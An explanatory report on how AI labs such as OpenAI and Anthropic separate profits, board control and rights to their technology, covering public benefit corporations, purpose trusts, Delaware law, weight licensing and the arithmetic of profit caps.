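# Capped-profit and public-benefit structures for AI labs, and how they divide intellectual property

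## How money, control and technology can be separated in an AI lab

Several of the companies that build the most capable AI systems have unusual corporate structures. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit and still has one at the top. Anthropic, which makes Claude, lets a trust whose members hold no financial stake choose most of its board. The founders of both companies wanted to raise very large amounts of private money without giving investors the final say over what the company builds. There are fairly few ways to do this. A lab can cap what investors earn, write a public purpose into its charter, or give board seats to a nonprofit, foundation or trust that is meant to protect that purpose (a "mission body"). It can also divide the rights to its technology between the business and the mission body.

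### Why labs want investors' money but not investors' control

The sums have grown quickly. In 2019 OpenAI expected to invest billions of dollars over the following years in computing, staff and supercomputers. In *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission*, OpenAI recalled estimating that it would have to raise about $10 billion to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. By May 2025 it put the cost of serving everyone at hundreds of billions of dollars, perhaps trillions (OpenAI, 2025). Anthropic's figures are on a similar scale. The company reported contractual obligations of $895.4 billion in November 2026, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. Its stock market listing that month, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), raised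 $81.3 billion, or about 9% of those obligations.

A plain nonprofit has trouble raising money like this. It can accept donations, borrow and charge customers, but it cannot sell shares in its future profits because the law forbids it to pay profits out. It also has trouble competing for staff, because rivals can offer engineers shares that might become very valuable and it cannot. Even a structure partway between a nonprofit and an ordinary company may deter investors. Fortune (2024) reported that some potential investors may have turned OpenAI down because of its structure and its limit on their profits.

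One worry about taking money on ordinary terms is that investors will favor launching models too soon. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told Time in 2024 that a lab gains a clear economic advantage from having the best model on the market early, while more time for testing gives its safety researchers more confidence that a launch is safe. If two more months of testing cost a lab a large share of a year's revenue, its investors would bear the full cost. If the lab skipped that testing and the model did harm, much of the harm would fall on people who own no shares, so even well-meaning investors have a reason to prefer the earlier launch. Economists call such harm an externality, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used the same word to explain why the company wanted an unusual structure.

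Another worry is how much value AGI could bring to investors. In 2020, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, speculated that a successful AGI project might capture all future value in the universe, which he said was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have." Not For Private Gain, a group that opposed OpenAI's later restructuring, quotes the remarks in *An Open Letter*.

These two worries need different remedies. A profit cap limits how much investors can make, but it does little about haste, since investors far below their cap still want revenue soon. Moving control of the board away from investors addresses haste but doesn't limit their profits. Neither remedy helps much if a commercial partner already has the right to run the technology as it likes.

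Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two former OpenAI directors who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, argued that immense profit incentives will make self-regulation unenforceable unless governments also intervene. Their argument leaves open how a lab should structure itself in the meantime.

### Profits, directors and use

In an ordinary company, a share carries a claim on the profits and a vote for the directors. The directors appoint the managers, and the managers decide what happens to the technology. Whoever owns most of the shares therefore ends up with three things at once:

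- the right to profits, meaning dividends and any rise in the value of the company;
- the right to choose directors, and so to replace the people who run it;
- the right to use the technology, or at least to decide who may.

No law requires an AI lab's money, control and technology to belong to the same people. The clearest example is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before it sells shares to the public. It describes five classes of stock, which separate rights to profits from voting rights in almost every possible way.

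| Class | Main holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | Yes | One per share |
| N | Mostly strategic business partners | Yes, the same as Class A | None, except where the law requires them |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| F | A company whose members are the seven co-founders | None | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the remaining directors |
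| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Certain limited matters only |

A critical column, the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), concluded that public shareholders will have "zero voice" in how the company is run. This is close to right in practice because, although public shareholders can vote, the founders have 50.1% of the votes on general matters and would win even if every other voter opposed them. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes Amodei's message after the listing: "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." The share classes allow Anthropic to keep that promise when its shareholders object, but don't require it to.

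OpenAI separates profits from control with fewer moving parts. By the account in OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the operating company, OpenAI Group, and can replace them at any time. Yet it held only 26% of the shares when the present structure took effect in October 2025, against roughly 27% for Microsoft and 47% for staff and other investors. If OpenAI Group had then gained $100 billion in value, about $27 billion of the gain would have gone to Microsoft and $26 billion to the Foundation, although Microsoft appoints none of the directors. (The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares later if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.)

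Neither set of share classes includes the right to use the technology. The company owns the technology, and holding shares does not entitle anyone to copy the code. But the company can grant the right to use it to an outsider with no shares or vote, through a contract that does not appear on the lab's ownership chart and can bind directors who join the board years later.

Any formal separation also has limits. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman. He returned as chief executive five days later, after a pressure campaign by Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff, many of whom held valuable equity. None of those groups had the right to appoint a director, but their power to threaten to withdraw money or labour was enough to reverse the board's decision.

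### The legal forms and the duties that go with them

Directors and trustees look after property that is not theirs, or not only theirs, so the law places a fiduciary duty on them to act with care and loyalty for those they serve. Latsonas (2026), in *The Punctilio of Humanity*, illustrates the duty with *Meinhard v. Salmon*, an American case about two men who leased and developed a property together. As the lease was ending, the landlord offered Salmon a new and more valuable opportunity, and Salmon took it without telling Meinhard. The court held that Salmon had breached the duty because the opportunity had arisen from the shared venture. An AI lab's legal form largely determines whom its directors owe this loyalty to.

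A nonprofit may earn money, but it may not distribute profits to owners. Latsonas compares it to a friend who cycles the length of Japan to raise money for a threatened library. She may deduct the costs of the trip, but everything else goes to the library. OpenAI's 2015 certificate of incorporation declares that the corporation "is not organized for the private gain of any person" and irrevocably dedicates its property to its purpose. Enforcement is the weak point, because donors and intended beneficiaries generally cannot sue to make a nonprofit spend its money as they expected. That leaves enforcement mostly to state attorneys general.

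Now suppose the same cyclist rides for backers who will keep whatever is left after costs, as in a conventional for-profit company. If she has promised money to the library as well as a return to the backers, she is running something like a public benefit corporation (PBC). A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of the people it affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated, has a statute for PBCs.

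OpenAI describes a PBC as "required to advance its stated mission", while Israel says more modestly that the form gives a board "a flexibility, not a mandate". Shareholders would find it harder to sue a board that put safety ahead of profit, but Israel knew of no way for the public to sue a board that put profit ahead of safety. Latsonas points out that Delaware's courts have not yet defined what the balancing duty requires, so an outsider would be wise to assume Israel's version. Companies can also drop the status. The Future of Life Institute, which publishes comparisons of AI companies' safety practices, records that Elon Musk's lab xAI became a benefit corporation under Nevada law in April 2023 and ended that status by amending its charter in May 2024.

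A capped-profit company limits each investor's total return to a set multiple of their investment, and any surplus goes to a mission body. No statute defines this form, so OpenAI created it by contract in 2019. TechCrunch calculated that one of the first investors who put in $10 million would reach the cap only after receiving $1 billion. According to Not For Private Gain, the contract also required the company to advance OpenAI's charitable mission above all else, which is much stricter than a PBC's duty to balance its mission against other interests.

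The last structure is the purpose trust. Trustees of a family trust serve named people, such as grandchildren, who can complain if the trustees neglect their duties. Trustees of a purpose trust serve a stated purpose instead. The main example among AI labs is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its special shares carry no claim on profits, so the trust gains nothing if Anthropic's value rises. The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, held a stake in OpenAI worth about $130 billion in October 2025. That stake gives the Foundation a great deal to spend on its mission, but it also gives the body supervising OpenAI a large financial interest in the company's growth. OpenAI presents this as an alignment of incentives, though a sceptic could fairly call it a conflict of interest.

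### What a lab owns, and how it can share it

Intellectual property (IP) means legal rights in intangible things. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide to US law by the firm Sidley Austin, explains that no single right covers an entire AI system. Each component is protected separately, and some have little protection.

| Asset | Main protection in the US | Where the protection runs out |
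|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Trade secret law and contracts | Copyright is unlikely, because training generates the numbers and no human author writes them |
| Code | Copyright | Covers the text of the code, not the algorithm or what the code does |
| Training methods | Trade secret law, sometimes patents | Secrecy gives no rights against a rival who discovers the same method independently |
| Training data | Trade secret law and contracts | At most a thin copyright in an original selection or arrangement |
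| Inventions | Patents | Need a human inventor and enough public disclosure for others to reproduce the invention |
| Names and logos | Trademarks | Cover the branding only |

An AI lab's most valuable asset is its model weights, the numbers that training adjusts to improve a model's predictions. They are also the easiest asset to take, and *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) notes that anyone who has them can usually rebuild the software needed to run them without much trouble. By mid-2026, US courts had not squarely established that copyright protects weights, so their owner depends on secrecy and promises. Trade secret law protects only information that the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. For a lab, these include encryption, restricted access and monitoring for unauthorised copying.

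An owner of IP can assign it or license it. If a cook sells her secret hot sauce recipe to a food company, that is an assignment. The company now owns the recipe, and she needs its permission to keep using it. If she instead keeps the recipe and lets a restaurant make the sauce for a fee, that is a licence. She can limit the licence to a field of use, such as serving the sauce to diners, and keep the right to bottle it for shops or license that right to someone else. When the licence ends, she can forbid the restaurant's chef to use the recipe and can sue, but the chef will still know it.

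Much the same applies to weights. A mission body could own them and license a business to sell products based on them, or the business could own them and license the mission body to do safety research. Licences for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, already commonly include limits of this general kind. *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a guide by the law firm Cooley for companies that use such models, lists restrictions on commercial use, acceptable purposes, volume and training competing models.

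Enforcing a limit depends heavily on who physically holds the weights. A lab that keeps them on its own servers and sells access can watch what customers do and cut them off. Once it hands the weights over, it can no longer cut off the licensee, who can also alter the model. Henderson and Lemley cite research in which removing 3% of a model's weights eliminated its safety guardrails. A mission body that legally owns the weights while a partner runs them in the partner's own data centres can sue, but may have few other ways to enforce a limit.

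### A short timeline

Google bought the London lab DeepMind in 2014, and Google DeepMind is now part of an ordinary for-profit company. OpenAI started as a nonprofit in December 2015 and created its capped-profit subsidiary in 2019. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic as a PBC in 2021 and added the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. On 28 October 2025 OpenAI announced its recapitalisation, which turned the capped-profit business into a PBC and replaced the capped interests with ordinary shares. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). As of early December 2026 OpenAI has neither listed its shares nor published a registration statement. OpenAI's *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026), dated 8 June, announced that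 the company had given US regulators a confidential draft and had not decided on timing. In November, Ryan's *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness* reported that the company was preparing to list in 2027.

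## Choosing a legal form and writing the purpose

Most startups that raise venture capital are ordinary Delaware corporations. Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (2026), attributes this to tax, lower transaction costs and investor expectations. A founder who wants to protect a social purpose can keep that form and rely on the directors' judgment, or choose one that limits their discretion to some degree. The forms differ considerably in who can object when a company abandons its purpose and in how easily its owners can change their minds.

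| Form | What binds the directors | Who can enforce it | The way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Delaware corporation | A duty to the company and its shareholders | Shareholders | There is no social purpose to leave |
| Delaware PBC | A duty to balance profit, the people affected and a stated public benefit | Shareholders with a large enough holding | A charter amendment, by majority vote unless the charter demands more |
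| Limited liability company (LLC) | Whatever duties the members write into their agreement | Usually the parties to the agreement | Whatever the agreement allows |
| Nonprofit with a for-profit subsidiary | The parent's directors serve its purpose; the subsidiary's duties depend on its own form | Mostly state attorneys general | The parent can sell the subsidiary but must keep the proceeds for its purpose |
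| UK community interest company (CIC) | A community purpose, a lock on assets and a cap on dividends | A public regulator | It can become a charity or dissolve, but not turn into an ordinary company |

### What each form commits a founder to

Weiss points out that directors of an ordinary corporation may spend money on safety and ethics whenever they can plausibly present it as good for shareholders in the long run, and that courts rarely second-guess them. For example, a lab that delays a launch for more testing can argue that a disaster would ruin its business. The company can also ask investors to promise in advance not to sue.

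Directors of an ordinary for-profit company take a legal risk when they openly put another goal ahead of shareholder value. In *eBay v. Newmark*, a 2010 Delaware case, the directors of the classified-ads site Craigslist had adopted a takeover defence to protect its community-minded culture from eBay, a minority shareholder. The court struck down the defence because it would not accept an openly declared policy of not maximising a for-profit company's value for its shareholders. A public-benefit corporation (PBC) can lawfully declare such a policy.

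An LLC is more flexible still. Delaware lets its members write an operating agreement that changes the managers' duties or removes nearly all of them. OpenAI ran its capped-profit business through an LLC and used this freedom to put the mission ahead of profit, but other members could use it to put the mission last. An LLC can therefore be the strictest or the loosest form in the table. An outsider has to read the operating agreement to tell which, and Delaware does not require the company to publish it.

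A nonprofit that wants investors can place its business in a subsidiary or joint venture. *Public Benefit and Private Profit* (Jones 2025) traces the American tax rules for this to a 1998 ruling about nonprofit hospitals that needed private capital. Under that ruling, a charity can share a venture's profits with investors and keep its tax exemption if it keeps control and the venture serves its charitable purpose. These conditions bind the parent's property quite firmly, but they bind the subsidiary only as far as the parent can use its control in practice. OpenAI's board met the limits of its control in 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and he returned within days under pressure from employees and investors.

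Attorneys general can choose to strengthen the arrangement. Those of California and Delaware attached conditions to OpenAI's recapitalisation, including a requirement for 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control, a change of mission or the loss of its right to appoint directors. The Grunin Center's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law*, an annual review from New York University, suggests that this scrutiny was probably due as much to OpenAI's size and visibility as to any system of enforcement. A ten-person lab that drifts from its purpose is unlikely to get the same attention.

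The UK's community interest company (CIC), which dates from 2005, is the hardest of these forms to undo. Its founders must satisfy a regulator that a reasonable person could see its activities as benefiting the community, and it must file a public report every year. An asset lock stops it from transferring assets for less than their market value, except to another asset-locked body, such as a charity, or for the community's benefit. A CIC with private shareholders can pay them at most 35% of its distributable profits. If it closes, shareholders get back what they paid for their shares, and any surplus goes to another asset-locked body.

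The dividend cap might hardly matter to an AI lab that spends its revenue on computing, because it would have no profits to distribute. The asset lock would matter much more, since code and model weights are assets. A CIC could sell its weights to an ordinary company at a fair price, but it could not sell them to its founders' next venture for a token sum. Venture investors, who hope to multiply their money when a company is sold or listed, would have little reason to buy the shares. The form suits a small lab funded by grants and fees.

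### The Delaware statute

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* contains the special rules for PBCs in eight short sections, and ordinary corporate law covers everything else. A PBC must name at least one specific public benefit in its charter. Reducing a harm counts as a benefit, so "lowering the risk of accidents from advanced AI" would qualify.

Directors must then balance the named benefit against the interests of shareholders and of the people the company affects. The statute sets no weights or order of priority, but a company can set its own in its charter, as OpenAI did by requiring its directors to consider only the mission in decisions about safety and security.

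The protection for directors is stronger than their duty to balance interests. A balancing decision satisfies their duties to the company and its shareholders if they were informed, had no conflicting interest, and did not choose something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Suppose a lab's directors read the test results for a new model, hear from the safety team and delay the launch by two months, at a cost of $3 billion in revenue. A shareholder who sued over the delay would almost certainly lose, and so would a shareholder who sued over safety if the directors had read the same results and launched at once.

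People outside the company have no claim under these sections. Under the Delaware Code, directors do not owe anyone a duty merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct.

Even a shareholder who won might get only a court order rather than damages. Delaware lets companies excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith, and most companies do so. Under the statute, a failure to balance by a PBC director without a conflict of interest does not count as disloyalty or bad faith "unless the certificate of incorporation so provides". A founder can therefore write into the charter that it does count, though few directors would welcome this, since it could put their own money at risk.

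The statute also requires a report. At least every two years a PBC must give its shareholders a statement covering:

- the objectives the board has set for the public benefit and for the people affected;
- the standards the board has adopted to measure progress;
- facts, judged by those standards, about how well the company has done;
- an overall assessment of its success.

The board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring them, then reports on its own performance. It need not publish the report or let an outsider check it, although the charter or bylaws can require annual reports, publication and a third-party standard. OpenAI has agreed with the two attorneys general to publish a report on its progress towards its mission at least once a year, which is more often than the statute requires. The Grunin Center notes that the agreement doesn't specify which measures OpenAI must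 report, how it should choose them or what outside benchmark would apply. OpenAI therefore still decides how to measure its own progress.

### Who can sue

Shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty only if, individually or together, they own at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares on the day they file. If the company's shares trade on a national exchange, the threshold is 2% of the outstanding shares or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less.

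The two tests give the same answer for a company worth $100 million, since 2% of that is $2 million. Above that size, a shareholder needs a smaller stake to sue if the company is listed, and for the largest AI labs the difference is enormous. The table uses two private valuations from Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO* and Anthropic's value at the end of its first day of trading from Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*.

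| Company | Valuation | 2% of that value | Smallest holding that can sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, unlisted, March 2026 | $852 billion | $17 billion | $17 billion |
| Anthropic, unlisted, May 2026 | $965 billion | $19.3 billion | $19.3 billion |
| Anthropic, listed, 19 November 2026 | $1.75 trillion | $35 billion | $2 million |

(The last valuation includes employees' options and restricted shares, so 2% of the shares actually outstanding would be worth somewhat less than $35 billion.)

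At the closing price of $97.17, a $2 million holding was about 20,600 shares, or roughly 1/875,000 of the company. A hundred people with $20,000 each could reach that amount together. OpenAI remains unlisted, so its shareholders must still meet the 2% test. Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation easily meet it, but an employee with $50 million in shares falls far short.

The test depends on share ownership, not voting power. Anthropic's public shareholders can meet it even though they would lose any general vote that the founders opposed, but the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust apparently cannot. The trust holds a single Class T share that it may not sell, according to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, and one share is neither 2% of the company nor worth $2 million on the market. If the trust thinks the board has neglected the mission, it has to use its power over board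 seats.

To sue on the company's behalf, a shareholder who meets the threshold must normally also have owned shares when the board made the disputed decision, and must usually ask the board to act first or explain why asking would be pointless. The court then applies a standard that protects almost any informed and disinterested decision. Investors can use the same section whether they think a lab spends too much on safety or too little, because shareholders' profits are one of the three interests that the board must balance.

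### Leaving the form

Delaware used to make it harder for a company to stop being a PBC. After the Delaware General Assembly created the form in 2013, dropping the public benefit required the approval of two-thirds of the shares. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) still had a section on the votes required for such amendments and mergers. Legislators removed those requirements in 2020, and the ordinary rule for charter amendments now applies, under which the board proposes the change and holders of a majority of the outstanding voting power approve it.

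A founder who wants to make the company's legal form or purpose harder to change has to put that protection in the charter, for example by requiring a two-thirds vote or the consent of the body that oversees the mission. Without such a provision, anyone with 50.1% of the votes can approve a change once the board agrees.

Anthropic has planned for the possibility that the trust's special stock passes to someone with no commitment to the mission. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the company's stock market filing, explains that directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions in that case. This protection lasts only while the provisions stay in the charter.

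The section that once set the special voting requirements now bars a nonprofit without shareholders from merging with a PBC, so a founder who starts with such a nonprofit cannot simply merge it into a for-profit company later. OpenAI kept its nonprofit and converted the business it controlled.

### Selling the company

An ordinary board has the least freedom when it sells the company. In *Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes* (1986), Delaware's Supreme Court held that once a sale has become inevitable, the directors must get shareholders the best price. Suppose a lab puts itself up for sale, and one buyer offers $100 billion in cash and plans to close the safety team, while another offers $90 billion in cash and would keep it. An ordinary board that took the lower offer would have a weak defense if shareholders sued. A PBC board can weigh the $10 billion that shareholders would lose against the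 interests of everyone else affected, and accept either offer.

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that Twitter's directors would have been obliged to sell to Elon Musk in 2022 even if they had thought him the wrong person to police public debate, because his offer was so far above what their advisers thought the company was worth. This slightly overstates the law. Delaware allows an ordinary board to refuse a generous offer if it concludes in good faith, and on reasonable grounds, that the company should stay independent. But a board whose own advisers value the company well below the bid will struggle to show those grounds, while a PBC board would have other reasons for refusing.

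This freedom has practical limits. Shareholders normally vote on a merger and could reject the $90 billion deal. A PBC board may also accept the $100 billion offer on the grounds that the money will do more good. Once a buyer owns all the shares, it can amend the charter and end the company's PBC status. A board that accepts less money for the sake of the mission should therefore get the buyer's promises in a contract that a third party can enforce.

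### Writing a purpose that someone could check

Because directors have so much discretion, the wording of the purpose matters more than the name of the legal form. Anthropic has changed its wording once. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, published wording from certificates Anthropic filed in Delaware. The 2021 version committed the company to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions replaced that ending with "for the long-term benefit of humanity", as quoted in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

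The newer wording helps a lab worried about distant risks because it makes the long term something directors should consider. But it is hard to think of a decision that would clearly breach it. "Long-term benefit" would cover both releasing a powerful model early so that people benefit sooner and holding it back so that they are safer. "Responsibly" is not defined. The verbs are more specific, but they commit the company to developing advanced AI, so the clause is an awkward basis for deciding to stop.

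Anthropic uses the capitalised term "Company Purpose" 42 times in its registration statement, by the Los Angeles Times's count, and warns investors that it may not achieve that purpose. Such warnings are standard in these documents, but it is difficult to say what failure would look like. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic has also pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. That pledge is easier to check, because in a few years anyone with the company's accounts should be able to tell whether Anthropic has kept it.

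A purpose clause can have some of the same precision. A founder might add this to a broad statement of purpose:

> The corporation will not release a new model until an evaluator independent of the corporation has tested it for the dangers listed in the corporation's safety policy, and the corporation has published the results.

A journalist could check this from public documents, and a shareholder could sue over a breach without arguing about what benefits humanity. But the board could shorten the list of dangers, hire a friendly evaluator or call a new model an update, so the charter would need to specify who approves the policy and what counts as a new model. Precise rules also become outdated quickly in a fast-moving field, and an outdated rule can do harm if changing it takes a two-thirds vote.

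A sensible compromise is to keep the purpose broad and make the procedures around it specific. The charter can require the company to publish an annual report measuring its performance against an outside standard, and can name the person or body that must agree before the company changes the standard. These requirements leave decisions to future boards but make it harder for them to act without outsiders noticing.

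### How companies with the form have behaved

Nobody has a full count of benefit companies. The Grunin Center verified close to 7,000 benefit corporations in the 13 jurisdictions with usable public records, including 3,057 in Colorado and 2,170 in New York. That total misses Delaware, which publishes no such list and is probably one of the main hubs. It also includes companies that may be inactive, since only about 1,000 of Colorado's were in good standing in April 2026. (A "B Corp" is something else, a company of any legal form that has passed an assessment by the nonprofit B Lab.)

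Few public benefit corporations (PBCs) have publicly traded shares. The Associated Press lists the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software developer Veeva Systems, which went public as an ordinary corporation in 2013 and became a PBC in 2021. All are much smaller than OpenAI or Anthropic, so they are weak evidence of how a board would behave with trillions of dollars at stake. Among newer AI labs, Discovery Loop chose the PBC form in 2026.

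The gaps in the records also make it harder to study how these companies behave, because researchers can't fairly compare them with ordinary companies without a list of them. One episode from early 2026 comes close to a comparison between AI labs. The US Department of War offered Anthropic and OpenAI similar contracts that gave the department wide discretion over how it used their models. Anthropic refused because it wanted protections against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government designated it a supply chain risk. OpenAI signed after adding a restriction of its own, and maintained that its contract had stronger safeguards than the one Anthropic had been negotiating.

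Both companies were PBCs with a duty to benefit humanity, and each could defend its choice as serving that duty. The Grunin Center concludes that the PBC form did not constrain them in this case, but acknowledges that one case cannot show that it never would. Customers reacted faster than any shareholder could have, and uninstalls of ChatGPT from Apple's app store rose 295% in the days after OpenAI announced the deal.

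### The case against the form, and for it

Jones is sceptical of PBCs because of what happened to OpenAI's earlier, much stricter structure. Investors pressed OpenAI to remove both the charity's control and the profit cap, even though the cap was so high that Jones calls it theoretical at best. Jones reasons that investors who would not accept a limit they might never reach are unlikely to give up real profits under a PBC's looser duty to balance profit with the public good. Jones expects them to act selfishly well before the two openly conflict.

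This is a serious argument, but it is based on one company, and Jones wrote before OpenAI's recapitalisation was complete. Investors got rid of the cap, but the nonprofit kept its right to appoint the directors after the attorneys general stepped in. Jones also does not call for abolishing the form. Ordinary law sets only a minimum standard of conduct, and Jones thinks it is still worth encouraging companies to aim higher, even if the effort rests on little more than faith.

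Weiss objects instead that the PBC form solves a problem startups rarely have. Silicon Valley investors seldom sue directors, partly because a reputation for suing would lose them future deals, and an ordinary board already has wide discretion. On this view, a PBC's extra protection matters mainly in unusual situations, such as a sale or an openly unprofitable decision. A safety-minded founder may worry most about those situations.

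Defenders of PBC status make fairly modest claims for it. Anthropic's *The Long Term Benefit Trust* describes it as a "baseline" that gives the board legal latitude, and the company added the trust because it wanted more than that. The Harvard Law School Forum article adds that Anthropic's founders think safety and commercial success go together, since a lab can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. The form also has some value as a warning to investors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic told investors it might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its purpose, even if that reduced near-term shareholder value. Anyone who bought shares after reading that would have less reason to complain if it happened.

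Weiss also worries that unusual structures drive away the capital and talent that responsible labs need. Anthropic's experience counts against this, at least for the PBC form, because the company raised $65 billion privately in May 2026 and had a record listing in November. A less famous lab might have a harder time. But investors have little reason to fear a duty that leaves the board free to favour them, and a founder who wants the company to keep to its purpose when doing so costs money will have to add a more binding provision to the charter.

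## Capping what investors can earn

A profit cap is one provision that still binds investors when it costs them money. How much it leaves for the body responsible for the mission depends heavily on details that announcements tend to omit, such as who is paid first and whether the cap, set as a multiple of the investment, can rise.

### How a cap pays out

Suppose investors put $100 million into a lab under a cap of five times their money (5x), so they can receive at most $500 million. The lab's payouts over the years, from dividends or a sale, could follow either of two rules. Under an investors-first rule, the investors collect everything until they have received $500 million, and the mission body collects everything after that. Under a pro rata rule, the two share every payout in fixed proportions, say 80% to the investors and 20% to the mission body, until the investors have received $500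 million. The mission body then takes the rest.

| Total paid out | Mission body's take, investors first | Mission body's take, pro rata |
|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $0 | $60 million |
| $500 million | $0 | $100 million |
| $625 million | $125 million | $125 million |
| $2 billion | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |

At $625 million or more, the rules give the same result, because 80% of $625 million is the investors' full $500 million. The order of payment affects the amounts only in less successful outcomes, but those are much more likely for a startup. It also affects timing, since a mission body that is paid last may have nothing to spend while the technology is being built.

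The contract also has to define what counts towards the cap. Dividends and sale proceeds obviously should, but it is less clear how to treat fees an investor earns as the lab's supplier, or the sale of a stake that is halfway to its cap. If the buyer gets a new cap based on the higher price it paid, the total that investors can take out of the company rises with each such sale.

### OpenAI's 2019 terms

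When OpenAI announced its capped-profit company in March 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, a limit it called "commensurate with the risks in front of us". It negotiated each investor's cap separately and expected to set lower caps for later investors as the company made progress. Employees' returns were capped too, and everything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. Only directors with no financial stake could vote on payouts to investors and employees. In the announcement, OpenAI did not explain the order in which the parties would be paid.

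A 100x cap is very generous. An investor who reached it after ten years would have earned about 58% a year, and one who reached it after twenty years about 26%. The cap applied only to the earliest investments, though. Fortune (2019) reported that the first round included the venture firm Khosla Ventures and the charitable foundation of LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, but not Microsoft.

Information about the later caps is patchy. Weiss cites a rumour in Forbes that Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019 had a cap of 20x. According to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a post on an online forum, Sam Altman put the cap at "single digits now" in 2021. Court documents offer some indirect support for a figure in that range. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reported that Microsoft, in planning documents from early 2023, aimed for $92 billion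 on about $13 billion invested, or roughly seven times its money. That target may differ from the cap.

According to the same forum post, The Information and The Economist both reported a later change that would raise the caps by 20% a year. OpenAI has not acknowledged the change, so it is best treated as credible but unconfirmed. If the reports are right, it was a very large concession to investors. At that rate, a 100x cap would become roughly 620x after ten years and 3,800x after twenty.

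There is a reasonable case for letting a cap grow somewhat. A fixed multiple is worth less to investors the longer it takes to arrive, so a fixed cap gives them a reason to want their money quickly, and caps are partly meant to discourage such haste. But 20% a year is far more growth than this purpose needs. Investors who have not yet reached such a cap will never reach it unless their stake grows in value by more than 20% a year. Growth of 5% a year would still reward patience, and would raise a 20x cap to only 53x after twenty years.

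### A capped claim against a flat share

OpenAI eventually replaced the nonprofit's claim on the surplus with a flat share of the company, initially 26%. The following example illustrates this trade with simple, invented figures, not OpenAI's actual terms.

Suppose investors put in $10 billion at an average cap of 20x and are paid before the nonprofit. They can receive at most $200 billion, and the nonprofit gets whatever is left.

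| Total paid out | Investors' take under the cap | Nonprofit's take under the cap | Nonprofit's take with a flat 26% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 billion | $150 billion | $0 | $39 billion |
| $270 billion | $200 billion | $70 billion | $70 billion |
| $500 billion | $200 billion | $300 billion | $130 billion |
| $5 trillion | $200 billion | $4.8 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The nonprofit gets the same amount from the cap as from the flat share when the total minus $200 billion equals 26% of the total, which happens at about $270 billion ($200 billion / 0.74). The flat share gives the nonprofit more below that total, and the cap gives it more above, by an amount that grows without limit.

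The capped claim does badly in the modest outcomes because of the payment order, not the cap. If the nonprofit had also collected 26% of every payout from the start, it would have received $39 billion at $150 billion and the full $4.8 trillion at $5 trillion, and it would never have done worse than with the flat share. OpenAI's nonprofit seems to have had a much smaller share of early payouts. Not For Private Gain's *November update* puts its earlier stake at about 2% of the equity, based on reporting from 2023, plus the right to all profits above the caps. A 2% share of $150 billion is $3 billion.

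If the limit grows by the reported 20% a year and all the money arrives at the end, the investors' limit would be about $1.24 trillion after ten years, and the crossover would rise to about $1.7 trillion. After twenty years the limit would be about $7.7 trillion. Even if the company paid out $5 trillion at that point, the nonprofit would get nothing, whereas a flat 26% share would give it $1.3 trillion. The growth rate could therefore matter more than the original multiple, though it got far less public attention.

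### Why OpenAI dropped the cap

Investors wanted OpenAI's profit cap removed. Weiss cites a Reuters report that the $6.6 billion OpenAI raised in October 2024 was contingent on the company changing its structure and removing the cap within two years. According to Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, investors in the company's two most recent rounds could reportedly claw back $26.6 billion, plus interest, if it did not end the nonprofit's control by certain deadlines.

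OpenAI gave a different reason in May 2025. According to Mint, the company argued that a capped structure had made sense when a single AGI effort looked likely to dominate, but no longer did "in a world of many great AGI companies". If several labs share the market, none of them may ever earn profits above the cap. The nonprofit would then lose little by giving up its claim on those profits, but investors would also lose little by keeping the cap. The argument therefore favours removal only if the cap has other drawbacks, such as complexity or the difficulty of explaining it to new investors.

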